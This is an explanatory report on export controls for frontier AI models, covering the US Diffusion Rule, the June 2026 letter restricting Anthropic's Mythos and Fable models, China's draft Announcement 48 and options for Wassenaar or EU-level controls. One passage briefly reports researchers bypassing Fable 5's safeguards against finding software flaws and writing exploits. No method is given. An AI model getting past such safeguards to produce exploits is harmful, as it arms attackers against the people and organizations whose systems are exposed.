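# Multilateral export controls on frontier AI models: drafting a shared text and implementing it nationally

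## What export controls are and how they apply to AI models

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology can go to a foreign country or person. States use these laws mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from governments and groups that might misuse them. Many controlled items, such as industrial lasers, certain chemicals and computer chips, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

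Governments have recently begun to apply export control law to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The United States, acting alone, wrote a control on the most advanced models in January 2025 and restricted two particular models by letter in June 2026. China, also acting alone, proposed controls on a range of AI technologies in October 2026. A multilateral control would be a text that several states agree on and each enforces through its own law, as many states already do for missile parts and the ingredients of nerve agents. No such text on AI models had appeared by early December 2026.

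Export controls differ from trade sanctions, although the two increasingly overlap. In a June 2026 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta explain that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas sanctions target one state or buyer to change its behavior. Export controls also have a basis in international law, since the Geneva Conventions and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, oblige states to regulate trade in sensitive items.

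### Lists, licenses and catch-all controls

Most export control work starts from a control list. Each entry describes an item by exact technical parameters, so that an exporter can check whether a product needs a license, the government permission for a controlled export. These parameters change over time. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, since 20 November 2026 the European Union has controlled rechargeable battery cells only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. The same update tightened the entry on machines that build DNA and RNA, which now covers those that can make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500.

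Entries carry codes, which the United States calls Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). The first digit gives the category, and the letter gives the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. The American entry for AI models was 4E091, technology in the category for computers. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered the unpublished weights (a model's learned numbers) of models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, and exporters needed a license for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, believed when it wrote the entry that no existing model met the threshold. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

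In a license application, the exporter tells the authority who the buyer and final user are and how the item will be used. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes Korean rules that took effect in September 2026. They require the exporter to verify this information before applying, and to stop the shipment and consult the authority if the deal later changes. Some controlled exports don't need their own application. For example, the EU gives exporters a standing authorization for many items bound for nine partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

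Control lists lag behind technology, and unlisted items can also do harm in the wrong hands. Catch-all controls therefore require a license for unlisted items because of their end use or end user. In a second SIPRI paper, on AI algorithms, training data and models, Kolja Brockmann says the usual triggers are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. American law also lets the Commerce Department send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it needs a license for specified exports. The department can do this even if the company has broken no rule and the item is not on any list.

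Many export licenses also restrict re-exports, which are onward shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Korea requires its exporters to consult the authority again if a foreign buyer asks for consent to resell. The United States goes much further and controls some items wherever they are. These are goods of US origin, foreign goods that contain more than a small share of US content, and certain foreign goods that are the direct product of US technology or equipment. Entry 4E091 came with a direct-product rule, under which a model that a foreign company trained abroad on certain US-controlled chips would have needed a US license to leave the country where it was trained.

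### Goods, software and technology

Goods are easier to control because customs officers can inspect them. Software and technology usually cross borders as data, and the law treats the two differently. An AI model could count as either, and its classification affects which legal test applies.

Export controls cover software that is named in a list entry or "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. In export control, "technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and models, and technical assistance from people with the relevant know-how. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" to reach the performance that puts the product on the list. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt.

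These tests suit narrow tools. Suppose a defense contractor labels its own sonar recordings and trains a model on them to recognize submarines. The choice of data shows what the model is for, so an authority can argue with some confidence that the contractor specially designed it for a listed acoustic system. Brockmann notes more generally that many arms producers curate proprietary data sets, which makes their models easier to classify. A frontier model, by contrast, may help an engineer with sonar, but it also writes contracts and corrects homework, and nobody designed it for sonar. Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would usually fail the "required" test even if the finished model passed it. He also warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely useful models and training data without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

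Existing control lists can cover a specialized military model without mentioning AI, and a catch-all control can cover any model destined for a weapons program. A general-purpose model exported to an ordinary customer mostly remains uncontrolled, whatever its capabilities. This gap has led to proposals for list entries that cover AI itself. Brockmann's suggestion is limited to entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with parameters that would help exporters classify the underlying models and training data.

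### The four regimes

States could each write their lists alone, but a control by one supplier achieves little if another supplier will sell the same thing. Groups of supplier states have therefore formed regimes, which agree on common control lists and guidelines. There are four:

| Regime | Founded | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology |
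| Australia Group | 1985 | Items usable in chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items |

The Wassenaar Arrangement matters most for AI models because its dual-use list is the broadest and already has categories for computers, telecommunications and information security. It also keeps a munitions list. Its founders reached agreement in 1995. According to the Arrangement, 42 states take part, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most EU members, but not China. Members decide everything by consensus.

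The four regimes are informal groups, and none can create legal obligations by itself. The WTO (World Trade Organization) describes Wassenaar decisions as politically binding, which means that a government that ignores one breaks a commitment to its partners but does not break the law. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves the decision to allow or refuse any transfer to each state alone. The Australia Group (2026) likewise reports that its participants keep sovereign control over licensing and enforcement. A company has a legal duty only once its own government, or the EU, has written the agreed entry into law, a step called transposition.

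Changes agreed in multilateral regimes take time to become law. A set of changes that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025 became EU law on 20 November 2026. Norway, which is outside the EU, then copies the EU list into a national regulation, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains. One edition of Global Affairs Canada's guide to the country's controls takes its Wassenaar entries from the December 2023 list and its Australia Group entries from June 2023. The UK government's control list (2025) marks each entry that comes from a regime with a code letter, such as W for Wassenaar or A for the Australia Group, so readers can see how much of the national text comes from multilateral agreements.

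Non-members also use the lists. As head of the Wassenaar secretariat, Molnár (2026) called them a public good open to any country in *General Debate Statement*, and many states outside the Australia Group use its lists in their own law. If a regime ever adopted an entry on AI models, the entry would probably apply well beyond the states that negotiated it.

### How a model reaches a foreigner

A model can reach someone abroad in three ways, and the older law fits them unevenly.

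In the first, the weights themselves go abroad. The weights are a very large file, and anyone who has it can run and modify the model without asking the developer. A developer may send the weights privately to a foreign customer or data center, or a thief may copy them. A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight rather than closed. A private transfer is much like any other export of software or technology. Publication is harder to control, because public information is generally exempt and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

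The second way is hosted access. A user abroad types a request into an app, or a program sends one through a programming interface (API), and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer without the weights moving. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States while their capabilities reach the world through cloud services. Hoefer (2026) asks in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* whether the export is then the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability. Export law has settled answers for sending a file, but it had none for a service that replies in real time until the Commerce Department supplied one.

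On 12 June 2026 the department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which required a license before any foreign person anywhere could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. The department enforced this as a ban on access. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two parts of that position as novel, that a model is itself a controllable item and that giving access to it is an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Such an order can also cover indirect use. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools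 and automated agents may call a restricted model in the background, on behalf of foreign staff who do not know they are using it.

The third way is by sharing know-how. An engineer who understands how a lab trains its models can explain it to a foreign colleague by email, on a call or in person. Export law has long covered this as technology or technical assistance. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The June letter used the same idea, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees until a second letter, two weeks later, exempted them for Mythos 5.

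The routes can also overlap. A foreign developer with only hosted access can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Some of the capability then leaves the country even though the weights do not, which is one reason a control on weights alone may not satisfy governments that want export controls.

### What states hope to gain, and what controls cost

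Cyber attack is the aim with the most direct evidence. The June letter followed a report that researchers had bypassed safeguards on Fable 5 meant to stop the model from finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The seriousness of the finding is still disputed. Anthropic described it as narrow and said that other models on the market could do the same things, and Hoefer notes that almost everything on the public record is secondhand. The letter gave no specific reason, but it cited laws against the diversion of civilian technology to adversaries' military intelligence services.

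Military use is the traditional concern of export control, and armed forces are already buying and adapting civilian AI for weapons, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Another concern is that a sufficiently capable model might help someone design a weapon they could not have designed alone. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the purposes of the American rule of January 2025 included addressing both concerns, along with cyber operations and mass surveillance.

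Governments are less open about wanting to protect a commercial lead. Bromley and Maletta describe the American chip controls on China since 2018 as having two aims, to slow China's military and to keep the United States ahead in technology. These aims can conflict, because a country that wants to lead a market also wants the world to buy its products. When BIS (2026) announced new chip rules in November, it promised both to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and to prevent its misuse. Mixed motives also make agreement with other states harder, because partners may accept a control that keeps dangerous tools from dangerous people but refuse to help one country protect its companies.

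The main drawback of export controls is lost trade. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the January rule, it said the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended the trading partners it placed in a second tier. A year later, Anthropic claimed that if the government applied the standard behind the June letter to every company, new releases by all frontier developers would essentially stop. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but its report that the order affected hundreds of millions of users of a commercial product gives some idea of the scale.

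Export controls also harm allies. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders trying to fix them as it is to attackers. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order on 26 June, American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, while their counterparts in friendly countries had to wait. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, warned that American controls on the best models could return at any time and argued that Korea must keep building its own (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). If enough allies follow that advice, the controls will have created new suppliers that they don't cover.

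### The position in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have export controls on AI in force or pending. The United States no longer has an entry for model weights on its control list, but it has shown that it can restrict a model overnight by letter. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's draft would ban or require a license for the export of 23 AI technologies. Exporters must already register such exports while the government finalizes the text.

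No regime list is known to name AI models. The EU list combines the entries of all four regimes. The version in force since 20 November 2026 added chips and chipmaking equipment, but accounts of its changes mention no entry on models. The Australia Group discussed the benefits and risks of AI at its Paris plenary in June but announced no entry on models. Wassenaar's 2025 changes concerned lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

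The same statement set the next plenary for Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No public account of the plenary's outcome had appeared by 5 December. In late November the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still showed the December 2025 lists as current.

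## The controls on AI models that the United States and China have written

No export control regime's list is known to name AI models, so officials drafting a shared text would have to start from three national documents: the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the American letter to Anthropic of June 2026 and China's Announcement 48 of October 2026. The American rule and the Chinese draft use the same number as a threshold, while the letter has no technical threshold.

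### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, because a country that cannot buy them in large numbers will struggle to train a frontier model. The rest concerned the weights of trained models. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a model's design and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while new weights take thousands of advanced chips and several months to produce. People who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than people who use it through an app.

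BIS set the threshold for ECCN 4E091 at 10^26 operations of training compute, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not set the threshold lower because weaker models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have had no effect. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

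#### Counting the operations

Under the entry's technical notes, the total included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), but not collecting and selecting data. BIS illustrated the method using a very simple model with N weights. For each example in the training data, the computer needs about 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D examples takes about 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, a model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), if every token passed through every weight.

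The notes also covered models that learn from the output of other models. Without a special rule, a company could use most of its compute to train a large model, have that model write training data, and then export a smaller model whose own training stayed below 10^26 operations. BIS therefore required the exporter to add the operations used to generate the data if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. If the weights of that other model were unpublished, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, the exporter added only the training operations of the largest, and no operation counted twice.

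#### Models outside the entry

Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also said that they benefited independent safety researchers and small companies, which had built many of the leading translation apps on them. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks only "for now," and promised to keep watching.

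Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS left these new models outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the training operations. The explanatory part of the same document gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25. The figure in the binding note would have governed, but a company close to the limit would have had good reason to ask BIS which figure applied.

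Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Exporters needed an estimate of the compute required to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on a set of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with less compute than this estimate did not need a license. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported without one. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, and BIS specified that it should not fall when training methods became more efficient. Companies could classify their own models, relying on guidance from BIS or on opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to decide.

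#### Destinations and security conditions

Exporters needed permission to send controlled weights to any country, but whether they got it depended largely on where the recipient was headquartered. BIS named 18 partners that it considered unlikely to let the technology reach the wrong hands: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list included only ten of the 27 EU members, omitting countries such as Austria, Poland and Portugal.

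Companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States or a partner country could receive weights under a license exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual application. They could also hold the weights in a third country, except Macau and the countries in group D:5 of the American regulations, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Other companies faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant made a strong case. A British bank could therefore have run a controlled model at its branch in Brazil, while a Brazilian bank would have had little chance of getting permission to run it at its branch in London. BIS also exempted permanent employees of American and partner-country companies from the deemed-export requirement, so American developers could have kept their foreign engineers working on these models.

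AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulation, reproduces the security conditions attached to the license exception. The data center had to meet the US government's standards for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted to exclude people who had worked for the governments, armed forces or intelligence services of D:5 countries. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used.

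One condition dealt with slow theft, in which an attacker copies the weights a little at a time through a legitimate connection. The operator had to set a maximum output rate for every interface that could access the weights. If an attacker could extract all the weights within six months at that rate, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, secured API. An interface that sends about 63 kilobytes a second could transmit one terabyte of weights in six months.

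The deadline for these conditions was 15 January 2026, eight months after companies had to start following most of the rule.

#### Reach beyond American borders, and the end of the rule

BIS adapted an older rule about factories to extend the entry to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips. The regulation treated the data center as a "plant" and its chips and servers as major components of that plant. A controlled model stayed under American jurisdiction even if a company later fine-tuned or compressed it on other equipment.

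The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned American cloud providers that a foreign company's American subsidiary might rent servers in the United States, train a controlled model there and send the weights to its parent. It told providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign if the parent was outside the partner countries. It also told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and then to apply for a license or tell the customer to do so.

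BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access, so people abroad could keep using the most advanced American models through apps and APIs. The bureau described this as a way to spread the benefits of AI while limiting the risk that weights would leak.

Companies never had to comply with any of this. In May 2025, the month most obligations were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until a November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the later rule's statement that the original "has never been enforced." Holland & Knight notes that BIS also removed the license exception and the provision on foreign-made models. Drafters can borrow detailed wording from the American entry, but they have no record of how exporters and licensing officers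 would have handled it.

The replacement controls chips rather than models. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Chips already installed abroad can come under the control if the data center later takes on such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

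### The letter to Anthropic of June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 named the Mythos and Fable models instead of describing them technically. The license requirement covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and access by foreign persons. The letter came ten days after an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI developers on the release of frontier models.

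The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also allow the department to send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

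Both grounds could be challenged. The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the department applied it to every foreign person, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that. The letter did not identify any item for which the models were "required," the usual test for controlled technology. The department had also long held that remote use of software is not an export. However, the two models' reported hacking abilities do give some factual basis to its concern about foreign intelligence services.

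The order led to a worldwide shutdown because it depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably check in real time, as The Next Web (2026) reports. An online service can usually estimate where its users are, but location does not establish nationality. A Canadian student in Ohio, for example, counts as a foreign person. The Diffusion Rule would not have caused this problem, because it did not restrict hosted access and it exempted the developer's permanent staff.

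The second letter, on 26 June, relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees. On the same day another AI developer accepted a similar restriction without a license requirement. It announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It described this as a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process for future releases.

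The department lifted its order around 30 June and 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing it, although accounts differ on which limits remained for Mythos 5. The episode did not lead to a new entry on the American control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on that list, to publish technical parameters that would show all developers which capabilities concern the government.

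Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the order, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which the company asserts a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform. The company, which has employees in Canada, argues that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and wants the court to cancel it and block its enforcement. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. Now that the department has lifted the order, the court may find nothing left to decide, which would leave open whether the government can control a model in this way.

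### China's Announcement 48 of October 2026

In Announcement 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, recent additions to the catalogue mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance of world production gives it leverage over other countries.

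Companies can export technology from China freely unless the catalogue or another law provides otherwise. They may not export prohibited items, and they need a license for restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the revision, counts 23 AI technologies in the draft, of which the ministries would prohibit 6 and restrict 17. The Ministry of Commerce says that most AI technology would remain free to export. Comments closed on 15 November and no final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the terms here are those of the October draft.

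#### Three tests for large models

The most important restricted item is the core technology of large AI models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 operations;
- at least two trillion parameters, the learned values whose number measures a model's size;
- a "global leading" level of capability, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

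These tests would cover very different numbers of models. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, reported in October that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations and that the highest was about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Several other Chinese developers had models close to or above one trillion, and their next releases could well exceed two trillion.

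The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. Rankings can come from Chinese or foreign testing organizations or from large industrial platforms, and the draft does not specify which. A model can qualify through overall performance, skill at particular tasks, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other measures. A model could therefore need a license because of one strong result on a narrow ranking, even if it was otherwise well behind the frontier.

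"Core technology" also covers much more than the American entry did. Besides weights, it includes important checkpoints (copies saved during training), underlying source code, architecture designs, and methods for improving training or making a finished model run faster. A company that kept its weights in China but sent its training methods to a foreign partner could still need a license.

#### Sensitive data and sensitive uses

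Some of the other AI items do not depend on a model's size. Chinese data law classifies some sensitive information as "important data" and, at the highest level, "core data." The ministries would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on core data, and restrict the export of those trained on important data. As Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, a model can fall under the control even if the data never leaves China.

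The draft makes two exceptions for models trained on important data. One applies if the data is lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, the important data has not substantially improved the model's ability to do core research in the relevant field, the company has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. Such a model may still need a license if it meets one of the three tests for large models.

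The ministries would also prohibit exports of AI technology for assisting cyber attacks and generating or altering malicious code. AI that helps find software flaws would be restricted rather than prohibited if it met the stated criteria, since defenders need it too. Exports of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, would need a license above certain levels of accuracy, success rate and ability to operate computer systems. The ministries would prohibit exports of some agent technology for critical infrastructure, the defense industry and core government systems.

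ChinaTalk thinks the list's controls on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and computing clusters are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, while those on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages are mainly meant for state security. Other governments would have much more reason to join a control on AI for cyber attacks than one that protects Chinese companies' designs.

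#### What counts as an export

China's Ministry of Commerce considers whether restricted technology leaves China. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company needs no export license to offer a restricted model abroad if the model stays on servers in China and foreign customers use it through an API, app, website or online software service. This exclusion covers only the service, so a provider that also handed over model files or controlled technical documents could still need a license.

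Giving a foreign customer the weights is an export, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property rights. Installing the model on the company's own servers abroad is also an export, although nobody else gains control of it. The ministry proposes an automatic license for this case. A lightweight version that runs on a customer's phone or computer would be excluded. The ministry has not defined this category in detail, and the law firm warns companies not to rely on a product label.

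The draft also does not cover technology that is already public, such as released open-weight models, and the ministry has promised automatic licenses for open-source releases and cross-border research. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

#### Registration already in force

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies with the Ministry of Commerce in advance. Exports that had begun but not finished by that date must also be registered. The requirement covers sales to foreign buyers, licenses for use abroad (including licenses of model weights), and any change that puts technology held in China under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

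ChinaTalk connects the provision on ownership with Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review forced the companies to undo the deal. Under the new system, the authorities could handle a similar sale through export controls, even if the company had moved abroad.

Registration is not a license, and a registered item may not end up on the final list. The form covers the recipient, the user and the intended use, as well as details of exports made without a contract, which may be a way to collect information on open-source releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a registration system, and it expects the ministries to use the data when they decide what to license.

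### The three texts compared

The clearest similarity between the American rule and the Chinese draft is the 10^26 threshold. ChinaTalk traces the number to President Biden's 2023 executive order, and China's Ministry of Commerce has said it consulted international practice. Both texts also leave ordinary hosted access unrestricted, unlike the letter to Anthropic.

| | US AI Diffusion Rule (ECCN 4E091) | US letter to Anthropic | China's Announcement 48 (large models) |
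|---|---|---|---|
| **Item** | Weights of closed models | Mythos and Fable models, by name | Weights, checkpoints, source code, designs, and training and acceleration methods |
| **Threshold** | 10^26 operations, rising with the best open-weight model | None | 10^26 operations, or two trillion parameters, or global top ten |
| **What counts as an export** | Sending weights abroad; release to some foreign persons in the US; transfers of some foreign-made models | Any transfer of the models, and any access by a foreign person | Moving the technology out of China, even to the company's own servers |
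| **Exemptions** | Open-weight models; weaker closed models; hosted access; permanent staff of US and partner companies | None at first; from 26 June, trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Public technology; hosted access; lightweight versions on devices; automatic licenses for open-source releases, own servers abroad and joint research |
| **Destinations** | License needed worldwide; exception for companies from the US and 18 partners; presumption of denial for others | Every foreign person, in any country | Any recipient outside China |
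| **Status in early December 2026** | Rescinded on 19 November 2026, never enforced | Lifted around 30 June and 1 July 2026; accounts differ on remaining limits for Mythos 5 | Draft; registration in force since 16 October 2026 |

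## Choosing a forum, members and legal form

The United States and China each impose their controls under their own law. Governments that want a shared text must first choose where to negotiate, whom to admit and how firmly to commit themselves. Their four main options are an entry on the Wassenaar list, matching controls that a smaller group adopts without waiting for the rest, a political declaration, and a binding treaty.

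### An entry on the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, when governments wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia, once a target of the controls, became a founding member of the new group, with the same say over its decisions as the United States.

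A list entry begins as one government's proposal. Technical specialists from the member states work on its wording and thresholds in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs. A separate General Working Group handles policy questions, and the Plenary, the annual meeting of all members in Vienna, adopts what the groups have agreed. A proposal that fails at the December Plenary has to wait a year. The think tank CFISS estimates that a new technology can take up to three years to reach the list. If a government had proposed in January 2025 to list models trained with 10^26 operations, when BIS believed that none existed, the entry could have taken until around the start of 2028 to be adopted.

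Consensus here means that no member objects, and a government that refuses a proposal does not have to explain itself in public. Changing an existing entry on the control list also requires everyone's agreement. This is a particular problem for AI models, because a compute threshold that looks sensible one year could catch dozens of harmless models a few years later, and a single member could stop the others from raising it.

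Russia has reportedly used this power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Bromley, Brockmann and colleagues attribute the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) gives the same account and describes the blocked items as emerging technologies. The European Commission's white paper of January 2024 was more careful, referring only to reports of Russian blocking (National Law Review, 2026). Members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't check which proposals failed or whether other members privately welcomed their failure.

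In December 2025 the members, including Russia, agreed on updates such as deleting entries on some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. An entry on AI models would be harder to agree on, because Russia would have to approve a control that most other members would then use against it. The United States might also object. It removed its own entry on model weights in November 2026 and seems unlikely to propose an international version soon.

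A member that ignores an agreed entry faces little more than criticism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement as soft law that relies on transparency and peer pressure. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and the other 40 have not been able to remove Russia because they cannot outvote it.

The main argument for using the Arrangement anyway is its reach. Members already have procedures for turning its entries into law, and many non-members copy the entries. The Arrangement has also listed software before, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls the 2013 entry on intrusion software the closest precedent for multilateral controls on a category of software.

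Governments worried mainly about biological and chemical weapons could go to the Australia Group instead. It has 42 member countries plus the EU, and neither Russia nor China belongs. Its mandate would limit it to models that help people make such weapons, so it could not cover cyber attacks. General-purpose models would also be just as hard to classify there. Still, getting 42 countries to adopt a narrow entry may be worth more than proposing a broad one that Russia refuses.

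### Common controls outside consensus

A plurilateral control is one that some states adopt together without the agreement of every member of a regime. The EU has developed the most formal version by reinterpreting a restriction in its own law.

The European Commission updates the EU control list every year, but its changes must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the international regimes or in treaties. While the regimes worked, this rule kept the EU in step with other countries. Once Russia began to block new entries, the rule meant that an item Russia refused in Vienna also stayed off the EU list.

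In its January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that if the member states confirmed among themselves that they would control an item blocked in Wassenaar, it would treat this as an international commitment and add the item to the list. The member states accepted a first set of commitments on 23 May 2025. The Commission published the resulting update on 8 September, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the 2022 invasion.

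#### What the 500 series contains

In an EU code such as 3A001, the first digit after the letter shows where the entry comes from. A 0 marks a Wassenaar item and a 3 marks one from the Australia Group. The new EU-only entries have a 5 there, which is why lawyers call them the 500 series.

The first batch covered quantum computers and chips with a Total Processing Performance of at least 6,000. This measure combines how many calculations a chip can do each second with the precision of the numbers it uses, and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores almost 16,000. On 15 April 2026 the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, which took effect on 20 November. The new entries cover chips that score as low as 1,600, if they are designed for data centers and have enough performance per unit of area. They also cover tools for making advanced chips, including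 several used with extreme ultraviolet light, and other items such as silicon carbide fiber equipment and precision rotary encoders.

The member states used the same update to narrow one control. Quantum computers stayed on the list, but a general entry no longer covers the technology for developing, producing or using them. A small group can evidently correct its list quickly, which is harder in a body of 42 members. The second round took just over seven months from commitment to law, including the two months in which the Council and the European Parliament can object.

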